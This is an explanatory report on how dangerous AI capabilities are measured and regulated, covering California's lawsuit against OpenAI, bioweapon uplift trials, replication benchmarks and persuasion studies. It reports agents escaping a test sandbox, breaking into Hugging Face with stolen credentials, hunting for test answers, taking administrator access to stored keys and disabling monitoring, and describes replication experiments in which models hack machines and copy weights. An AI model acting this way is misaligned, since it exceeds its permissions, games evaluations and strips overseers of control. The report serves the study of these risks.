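In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework and covers models that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on their own. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it could put stronger security controls in place. OpenAI said that its new security standards for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company has little reason to invent a finding that slows its own research, although a reputation for building powerful models is also good for business.

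OpenAI released the model in early September as GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project soon alleged that the company had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The new allegation concerned a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to meet the law's requirements, and it did not depend on whether Astra was Critical.

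In that document, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks as in the EU's Code of Practice. It would give the model a tier from one to three for each risk, with different safeguards for each tier. By mid-September OpenAI had published system cards for a preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 itself and for GPT-6 Astra. None of them gave a tier for any of the four risks.

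OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the newer Frontier Governance Framework explained how its practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI therefore treats the newer document as a description of what it already does. But SB 53 makes published frameworks binding, so a court could treat that document as a set of promises.

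Anyone can check this allegation by looking for the tiers in the three system cards, whereas checking the February allegation required a judgment about what the model could do. OpenAI could argue that its Preparedness ratings serve the same purpose as the tiers. This is plausible for cybersecurity, because Astra's Critical rating tells readers that OpenAI considers it very dangerous. The argument fails for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers privately, but that would probably not be enough, because SB 53 requires published summaries of risk assessments.

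### The Hugging Face attack and People v. OpenAI

California's own case against OpenAI began with an evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. AI agents running on those models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

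The state alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said that the agents reached five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. If a model steals the answers to a test, its score doesn't measure the skill being tested, but the theft is fairly good evidence that the model can hack.

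The attack also exposed a gap in laws that focus on the release of a model, because these models were still in development. A month later, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 so that companies would have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring.

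California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the public shares, such as when a factory pollutes a town's air.

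The caption and opening paragraphs of California's complaint against OpenAI don't mention SB 53. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes only the unfair competition and nuisance claims, as does Xinhua. SB 53 could still matter, because California courts allow a plaintiff to show that a business practice is "unlawful" by proving that it broke another law. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and SB 53 makes that illegal if the policies are part of the company's published framework.

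The older laws have some advantages for the state. The exposure of five datasets falls far short of a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, but a nuisance claim doesn't require harm on that scale. It also lets the state ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models. The unfair competition claim covers misleading statements to customers about safety in general.

The state is asking for fines of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

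Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The company told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the complaint it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes incidents in the complaint besides the Hugging Face attack, including one in which agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. Bonta also cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. In a November research report, the company found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

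California Attorney General Bonta doesn't have to prove that any model crossed a threshold. He says OpenAI knew that the models could find new vulnerabilities and carry out attacks autonomously, and he argues that this made the attack "entirely foreseeable". *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta compared AI at a press conference to cars and toys, which companies also may not test without proper safeguards.

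An evaluation can therefore help a plaintiff even if it is inconclusive. OpenAI's statement in February that it couldn't rule out High capability would be weak evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but better evidence that the company knew, five months before the attack, that its models might be capable of dangerous hacking. The August finding about Astra came too late to show what OpenAI knew in July. A company's lawyers might now advise it to be less candid about its doubts, which would be bad because precautionary classifications depend on admitting them.

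OpenAI has responded to the suit without denying that its models are capable. A spokesperson said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also said that since July it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, warned the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for identifying and disclosing misaligned behaviour. These steps might persuade a judge that a court order is unnecessary, but neither they nor the fact that other companies have the same problem addresses the allegation that OpenAI misled the public before the attack.

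The two sides also disagree about access to evidence. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the judge to order the company to hand over more, possibly including records of the evaluations in which the agents escaped.

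### Wording, measurement and conduct

Courts regularly handle disputes about both wording and conduct. A judge can decide a question of wording, such as whether the February safeguards required long-range autonomy, mainly by reading documents. For questions of conduct, the court relies on records and witnesses, which might show when OpenAI first saw signs of an escape and what it did next.

Disputes over measurement are harder to resolve. To decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, a court would need experts to explain what the proxy tests measured, and perhaps to rerun them on the same version of the model. The state has so far avoided such a dispute by suing over conduct and relying on capabilities OpenAI had announced.

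None of these disputes appears to have produced a court ruling on whether a capability evaluation was valid. The California case was less than three weeks old in early December 2026, and it could end without such a ruling. The evaluations would become central if OpenAI argued that its tests gave it good reason to think the sandbox would hold, because the state would then have to show what was wrong with the tests.

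## How is help with biological weapons measured?

Researchers measure a model's help with biological weapons as uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with the model than with a stated alternative, such as the internet alone. Uplift depends on the people as well as the model. An experienced virologist would gain little even from a model with perfect knowledge of virology, while someone with nobody else to ask might gain a lot from a mediocre one. Evaluators measure uplift on harmless substitute tasks and then have to argue that the results would carry over to weapons work.

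### Compared with what?

Before measuring uplift, an evaluator must decide whose performance to measure, on which task, against which alternative and over how long. Companies' thresholds leave much of this open. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers new types of weapon, and a model meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A trial with science undergraduates therefore provides evidence about CB-1 but hardly any about CB-2. Like the EU's Code of Practice, the CB-1 definition doesn't specify the alternative for comparison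 or put a number on "significantly".

Measured uplift can depend on what the control group is given. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had several leading models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. The novices with models did better on seven. On the eighth, a long virology design problem, they scored 53 per cent and the internet group scored 58. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that described the underlying method, and they think this meant participants had to read the information rather than find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which may have affected the result. Still, a company that gives its control group the best source will probably find less uplift than one that makes the control group look for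 it.

The length of a trial can change its result, because a model may only make people faster. Suppose novices need four weeks to learn a technique with a model and six weeks without it. A five-week trial would show a very large uplift, and an eight-week trial would show none.

The two groups also have to be alike, so researchers usually assign people at random to either a group with the model or a control group with only the alternative. They can then divide the success rate with the model by the success rate without it. The result, called the risk ratio, is 1 if the model makes no difference and 2 if it doubles the success rate.

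### Questions and computer tasks

The easiest evidence to collect comes from multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, which show what a model knows but not whether its answers would bring anyone closer to a weapon. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored twelve commercial models on their knowledge, how well they resisted repeated requests for harmful help, and how usable any harmful answers were. The three scores were only weakly to moderately correlated, so a regulator couldn't infer much about one from another.

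Jin and colleagues also found that an automated grader rated the harmful answers about 18 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than three human experts did. So they use the grader to rank models and not to measure absolute risk. A legal threshold is an absolute level, so a grader that is only good for ranking can't show that a model has crossed it.

Troubleshooting questions are harder to answer from a textbook. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. It has 279 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In the format Zhang and colleagues describe, a question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker has to identify all the true ones. Virologists averaged about 22 per cent. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models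 and colleagues.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent. The test measures a model's answers, not what anyone could do with them, so these results alone don't show that either model provides the "expert-level assistance" in California's SB 53. The virologists' average might also be much higher if they had an afternoon and a colleague to ask.

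The score depends on the version of the test too. Claude Mythos 5 scored 59 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 55 per cent on the version that Anthropic now uses. On the previous version, Mythos 5 scored 56 per cent and Opus 5 scored 59 per cent. The change of version reversed the order of the two models, though Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the 107 questions that don't need images, on which experts averaged 21.1 per cent. A threshold written as a score on this test would have to specify the version.

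When models did worse than experts on these tests, a company could cite the low score as evidence that its model wasn't very dangerous. METR argues that benchmarks alone are no longer enough, because models now beat the experts on most of them. A company can't cite a high score as the same evidence, but a high score also doesn't show that a beginner could make a virus with the model's help.

In agent tasks, a model uses tools to work through a long problem. Anthropic uses two such tasks in virology, each requiring the model to design a complete process for acquiring a pathogen. It treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Another test measures whether a model can design DNA orders that get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens. Evaluators can't build the viruses to check the designs, and Anthropic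 warns that the grading may reject some that would work and pass some that wouldn't. It plans to retire the test.

All of these scores leave out the person using the model. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with only the internet scored 5.1 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, and novices with models scored 27.7 per cent, slightly above the experts. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, novices scored 10.4 per cent without models and 41.3 per cent with them, and experts scored 31.0 per cent. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices didn't get everything they could from the models.

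Zhang and colleagues say in their summary that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5 per cent success rate means odds of 1 to 19. Overall accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a risk ratio of about 3.5. A company that had promised extra safeguards at "four times" would have to add them if it used the odds ratio, but not if it used the risk ratio.

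### Plans on paper

Planning trials come closer to the real threat, because participants must combine many steps. In 2025 Anthropic ran trials in which novices planned, on paper only, how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that the trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

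A study with so few people can safely support very few conclusions. Suppose four out of five participants succeed with a model and one out of five succeeds without it. If the model made no difference and five of the ten were going to succeed anyway, chance would produce a gap this large in the model's favour about one time in ten. Graders can get more information from a small group by awarding points for each plan, but the results then depend heavily on the graders.

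The trials of 2026 were still small. For its June 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gave seven chemists with doctorates the model and three others only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift, but with three people in the control group, one unusually weak chemist could account for much of the difference. Participants in these exercises generally used a helpful-only version of the model, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests.

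Anthropic also compared specialists with generalists. Biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. In the Mythos 5 exercise, three of the six teams had specialist knowledge of plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. These results are suggestive evidence about CB-2, which concerns whether a model can replace a scarce specialist.

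However, everyone in the exercise had a model, so it couldn't measure uplift directly. Instead, graders estimated how long the same work would have taken without AI. For Mythos 5, they estimated 72.5 working days on average. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the estimate was 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to the system card quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These estimates depend on the difficulty of the problem as much as on the ability of the model. The Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 teams worked on different problems, so the lower estimate for Mythos 5.2 doesn't show that it helps less.

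Anthropic's experts also rate a model's help on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that match a world-leading expert. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The chemists may have asked it about different things, but when three people disagree this much, the finding can depend on which experts the company hired.

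Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model has reached CB-1, and it treats its recent models as if they had. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, because the model had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and tended to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reaches the same two conclusions. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2, but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Together, the scores, ratings and time estimates do not provide a rule that another evaluator could apply.

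### A trial in a real laboratory

The strongest evidence comes from trials in which people attempt the laboratory work themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. Staff told them the goals but not the methods, and let them try as often as they liked.

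An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on those participants' devices.

Active Site registered its main measure of success in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The researchers lowered one criterion for success after the trial ended, but before they knew who had been in which group. An opposing lawyer would certainly ask about that change, and the researchers could answer that, given its timing, they hadn't made it to get a particular result.

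Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, and it runs from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half. Too few people succeeded in either group to tell whether the models helped, so the trial doesn't show that they were useless.

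Some results suggested that the models helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, and the difference met the standard. A developer could cite the first comparison and a regulator could cite the second. The first is safer to rely on, because having a model might affect who attends that many sessions. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

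The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The respondents' forecasts were also too high, at 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them, according to Hong and colleagues.

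*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to offer an alternative to some commentators' conclusion that chatbots can't teach tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a list and join them. The original records suggested that 56 people in the model group had chosen correctly and that only 12 of them (21 per cent) had then succeeded at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones.

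According to the notebooks, only 29 people had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Counting only them, the success rate at the bench was as high as 41 per cent. The models had often given bad advice on a step that needs no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence that current models are safe.

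### How many people would settle it?

Suppose a company runs a trial of about the same size and gets a more alarming result: 12 of 75 participants (16 per cent) succeed with its model, compared with 6 of 75 (8 per cent) without it. The risk ratio is 2.0, so a newspaper could fairly report that the success rate doubled.

The uncertainty is calculated on the logarithm of the ratio. Its standard error, a measure of how much chance affects the result, is the square root of (1/12 − 1/75 + 1/6 − 1/75), or about 0.47. The observed ratio of 2 has a logarithm of 0.69, and going 1.96 standard errors either side gives a range of −0.23 to 1.62. Converted back to ratios, this is a 95 per cent interval of about 0.8 to 5.1. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so the company can't rule out either no effect or a fivefold increase.

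If the same success rates recurred, about 135 people in each group would be enough to exclude a ratio of 1. But results vary by chance, and a new trial of that size would miss a true doubling about half the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 8 to 16 per cent, the company would need about 260 people in each group, or about 345 for a 90 per cent chance. Detecting a rise would show only that the model helps. Showing that it at least doubles the success rate, as a threshold might require, would take a larger effect or even more people.

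According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and most of the costs of such trials are fixed. METR considers finding good staff a bigger obstacle than money. A company could reduce the number of participants it needs by choosing an easier task. If 40 per cent succeed without the model and 80 per cent succeed with it, about 23 people in each group are enough to detect the difference. But easier tasks are less like making a weapon.

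Recording how far each person gets is a better way to save. In the Active Site trial, a larger share of the model group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which the count of complete successes did not show.

### Would the result carry over?

Critics of uplift trials can object that harmless tasks are a poor guide to real weapons work. Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, which could make their trial easier than real weapons work. But a real attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks, and might be more skilled or have accomplices.

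The main reply is that weapons work depends on some of the same basic skills. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, and that inexperience is therefore a weak barrier. If so, novices' success at a harmless task with a model's help is a real warning, but their failure is less reassuring because a determined attacker can keep practising. METR advises treating trials as one source of evidence among several, and points out that the Active Site trial covered only novices. Trials of whether models help experts design new weapons would be much harder, because researchers would have to recruit the experts and define success at something nobody has done before.

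Trials are also slow. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer must submit its report at about the time the model goes on the market, which leaves no time for a trial this long. METR proposes running large trials of several models about twice a year and using benchmarks in between. The trials would also show how far the benchmarks can be trusted.

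This would work for a model that runs only on the company's own servers, because the company can tighten the safeguards if a trial later goes badly. It doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can take them back. As a partial shortcut, an evaluator can use old transcripts to test a new model on the steps where earlier models gave bad advice, without recruiting participants.

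The "internet alone" baseline also keeps changing. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and both Active Site and Zhang and colleagues had to keep these away from their control groups. The control groups therefore searched the internet in a way that most people no longer do. This is probably still the right comparison for California's purposes, because SB 53 excludes only information that is available from sources other than foundation models. But a company that wants to know how much its new model adds to the current danger should compare it with the models attackers already have.

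Random assignment solves part of the problem, because both groups use the internet in the same month. An evaluator can also record the date and the permitted tools, and add a second control group with older models. Using older models as the only comparison would be risky, because a company that compared each model only with the one before could find almost no uplift every time while the total uplift kept growing. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave significant uplift over the internet alone. Biologists who had tested both models then rated Mythos 5.1 as no more helpful than Mythos 5, so its uplift by that comparison was zero.

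## How are autonomous replication and persuasion measured?

A model replicates autonomously if it sets up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. It persuades if it changes what people believe or do. Uplift trials don't suit either ability, because replication needs no human user and persuasion acts on people instead of helping them with a task. Researchers can divide replication into steps and test each one, but a full test on the open internet could release copies that nobody can shut down. Persuasion is fairly easy to test on volunteers, but people disagree about what kind and degree of influence is dangerous.

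### The steps of replication

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it off, but once copies are running elsewhere, somebody has to find and disable every one.

RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides this process into four parts. The model has to obtain resources, for example by passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. It also has to obtain its own weights, set up a working copy on the new machine, and keep its access to that machine.

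The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results over time for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worse at setting up copies and keeping access. The institute warns that its tasks are simplified, so a model that passes them might still fail in the real world. It had also seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, which is evidence about models' tendencies rather than their capabilities.

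RepliBench scores also depend on how evaluators count attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks under pass@10, which counts a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten tries about half the time. The institute's figures for 2023 to 2025 are averages over ten attempts, which is a much stricter measure. Pass@10 is the better guide to the danger if a model can fail nine times without anyone noticing, but the average is better if one failed attempt would alert the developer.

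### Why good scores on each step can mislead

Suppose replication takes five steps, and a model tested on each step separately succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

The steps probably aren't independent. Suppose half of all computer networks are easy, and the model succeeds at every step on them, while on the hard half it succeeds at each step 60 per cent of the time. It still averages 80 per cent on each step, but it completes the whole chain every time on the easy networks and about 8 per cent of the time on the hard ones, or 54 per cent overall. In the most extreme case, all the failures happen in the same runs, and the model completes the chain 80 per cent of the time.

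Dependence can also lower the chance of success. A model that buys a lot of computing time might spend the money it needs later, or attract the provider's attention. If a different 20 per cent of runs fail at each of the five steps, every run fails at some step and the model never finishes. So five scores of 80 per cent are compatible with any overall success rate from 0 to 80 per cent.

If the model can try each step twice and the attempts are independent, its success rate rises to 96 per cent per step and about 82 per cent overall.

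An evaluator can avoid most of this guesswork by measuring each step's success rate only in runs that completed the earlier steps. Multiplying these rates gives the overall success rate, even if the steps are not independent. This requires a test that runs from beginning to end.

### Tests of the whole chain

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the research group Palisade built such a test for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In most of their experiments, a model on one machine had to break into a second machine on an isolated network, copy a set of model weights and the supporting software onto it, and start a copy that answered questions. The researchers recorded eight milestones along the way.

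Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, attempted the task in 37 runs without refusing. It broke in and located the weights every time. It copied them in 32 runs and started the software in 26, but only 6 runs (16 per cent) produced a copy that answered. Its average success rate across the eight milestones was 86 per cent. Estimating the overall success rate from that average alone, as if the milestones were independent, gives 31 per cent. This is about twice the real rate because most of the difficulty was in the last step.

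Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81 per cent). Its predecessor was already good at most of the steps, so the average of separate step scores would have risen much less than the overall success rate. This is a serious problem for a threshold based on average progress, because a model could go from usually failing to usually succeeding by fixing one weakness.

These rates exclude refusals, which is right for a test of capability but makes a large difference to the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs. It succeeded in 33 per cent of the remaining runs, but in only 15 per cent of all 82.

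Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. They gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download and which can run on a single data-centre chip. Starting on a machine in Canada, it copied itself to three more machines, in the United States, Finland and India, in under three hours. Each copy attacked the next machine without human help. In the main experiments, the same model had succeeded in 33 per cent of runs. At that rate, three independent attempts would all succeed only about 4 per cent of the time. The demonstration shows that a chain of copies is possible, but gives little evidence of how often one would succeed.

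The machines in these tests were easy targets. Each had a single simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the model where to find the flaw. Each machine had chips powerful enough to run the copy, which few servers on the internet have. Claude and GPT copied Qwen's weights rather than their own, which stay on their companies' servers. The tests therefore left out stealing well-guarded weights, paying for computing power and keeping access for a long time, all of which are part of RepliBench's definition of autonomous replication.

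Real targets are harder to break into than systems prepared as tests, but agents sometimes succeed. In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, whose systems nobody had prepared as a test. The attack is good evidence about the hacking part of replication but only weak evidence about the other parts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that current systems could not combine, over long periods and in real environments, the abilities needed for loss of control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed agents inside four leading companies, was less reassuring. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected the robustness of such deployments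 to increase substantially within months.

Better experiments may not settle the matter. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded the validity of 19 studies published by August 2025 and rated none of them high on external validity. The two studies of replication suggested opposite conclusions. One was RepliBench; the other found that a fairly small model could copy itself in 70 per cent of attempts when it already had access to the target machine. Both could be right, since they tested different parts of the process.

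Uuk and colleagues argue that for the most dangerous abilities, responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic test. If so, and if a law required proof of replication in the wild, that proof could come only from an accident. A regulator would have to accept tests in closed networks, together with an argument about how much harder replication is in the real world.

### Who still tests for replication?

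While models were getting better at autonomous replication, companies were giving it less weight in their policies, as Air and colleagues document. Anthropic's policy originally treated replication as a reason to apply its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. In 2024 the company made replication a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and in 2026 it removed replication from the thresholds for that level. OpenAI moved replication to a research category in its Preparedness Framework, so the ability no longer holds up a release. The contents of the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* list levels for stealth and for machine-learning research but none for replication by name.

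There is a reasonable case for dropping a replication threshold, because replication is dangerous mainly in combination with other abilities, such as hacking and avoiding detection, and a company can set thresholds for those instead. But California's SB 53 makes companies follow their own frameworks, so the Attorney General can't enforce a replication threshold that a company has deleted. OpenAI does promise to assess loss of control in its newer Frontier Governance Framework, and the EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to do so. Replication could come back into the tests through those assessments.

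Ordinary public benchmarks are little help in measuring autonomous replication. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code, using an AI model they had checked against human experts on 597 questions. Five questions tested autonomy, and none tested self-replication, evading human oversight or automated AI research.

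This result partly reflects the choice of benchmarks. The six are mostly exams, such as MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects, and no exam question could show that a model can copy itself. The sample left out specialised tests such as RepliBench and *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark that defines levels of replication and persistence and scores models as they work at a command line. Still, the result means that a company can't meet its duties on loss of control by reporting its scores on popular benchmarks.

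The figure for persuasion looks much better but is nearly worthless. Prandi and colleagues calculate that the benchmarks' coverage of harmful manipulation is 88.2 per cent, but about 94 per cent of the questions behind that figure are about hallucination (stating false information as fact) or discriminatory bias. A model that gets a historical date wrong, for example, hasn't manipulated the reader. Only 642 questions in the whole collection are about manipulating, persuading or deceiving anyone.

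### How persuasion experiments work

Researchers usually measure a model's persuasiveness by having it try to persuade people. The largest published study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom took part in its three experiments, which covered 19 models and 707 political issues.

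Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100. They then talked to a model instructed to persuade them of one side, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, since people may change their answers just by thinking about an issue for longer. If the first group ends at an average of 58 and the control group at 48, the effect is 10 percentage points.

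An average effect of 10 points could mean that the model moved every participant by 10 points, or that it moved a tenth of them from one end of the scale to the other. The difference matters to a regulator worried about elections, because a small shift in a firmly held opinion won't change a vote.

The most persuasive model in its ordinary form, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, had an effect of 11.8 points. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

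As with uplift, the result depends on the comparison. In the first experiment, some people read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The conversation was 2.9 points (41 per cent) more persuasive than the message, which implies effects of about 10 and 7 points respectively. A company could therefore truthfully report an effect of about 10 points by comparing the conversation with nothing, or about 3 by comparing it with the message. The second comparison is more relevant to a law about what conversational AI adds to existing propaganda.

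Persistence also matters, because a change of opinion that lasts an hour has little effect on an election. A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained, so an immediate effect of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4.

Evaluators can combine effect, persistence and price into a cost for each lasting point of effect. Suppose a campaign pays £2 to get each person to start a conversation and 5 pence for the computing. If 4 points of the effect remain after a month, each lasting point costs about 51 pence per person. Free computing would reduce that only to 50 pence, because nearly all the money is spent on getting people to start the conversation.

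The main doubt about applying these results to the real world is whether people would talk to the model for as long outside a study. The participants were paid volunteers, but they seem to have been interested, because they continued for seven exchanges on average when they could have stopped after two and still received their fee. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues think it is unclear whether people outside a survey would sit through long political arguments with a machine. The study also measured opinions, not votes, donations or other behaviour.

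Compute thresholds are a poor guide to persuasive ability. Ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points of persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial run. The researchers also paired a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a second model that chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They estimate that the small model's initial training used about 7.5 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the AI Act's threshold.

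### Argument, falsehood and exploitation

A model might move someone's opinion by 10 points with good arguments, with lies, or by exploiting loneliness or fear, and all three would produce the same score. A law that limited only the score would therefore ban models even if they persuaded people with good arguments, as a good teacher does.

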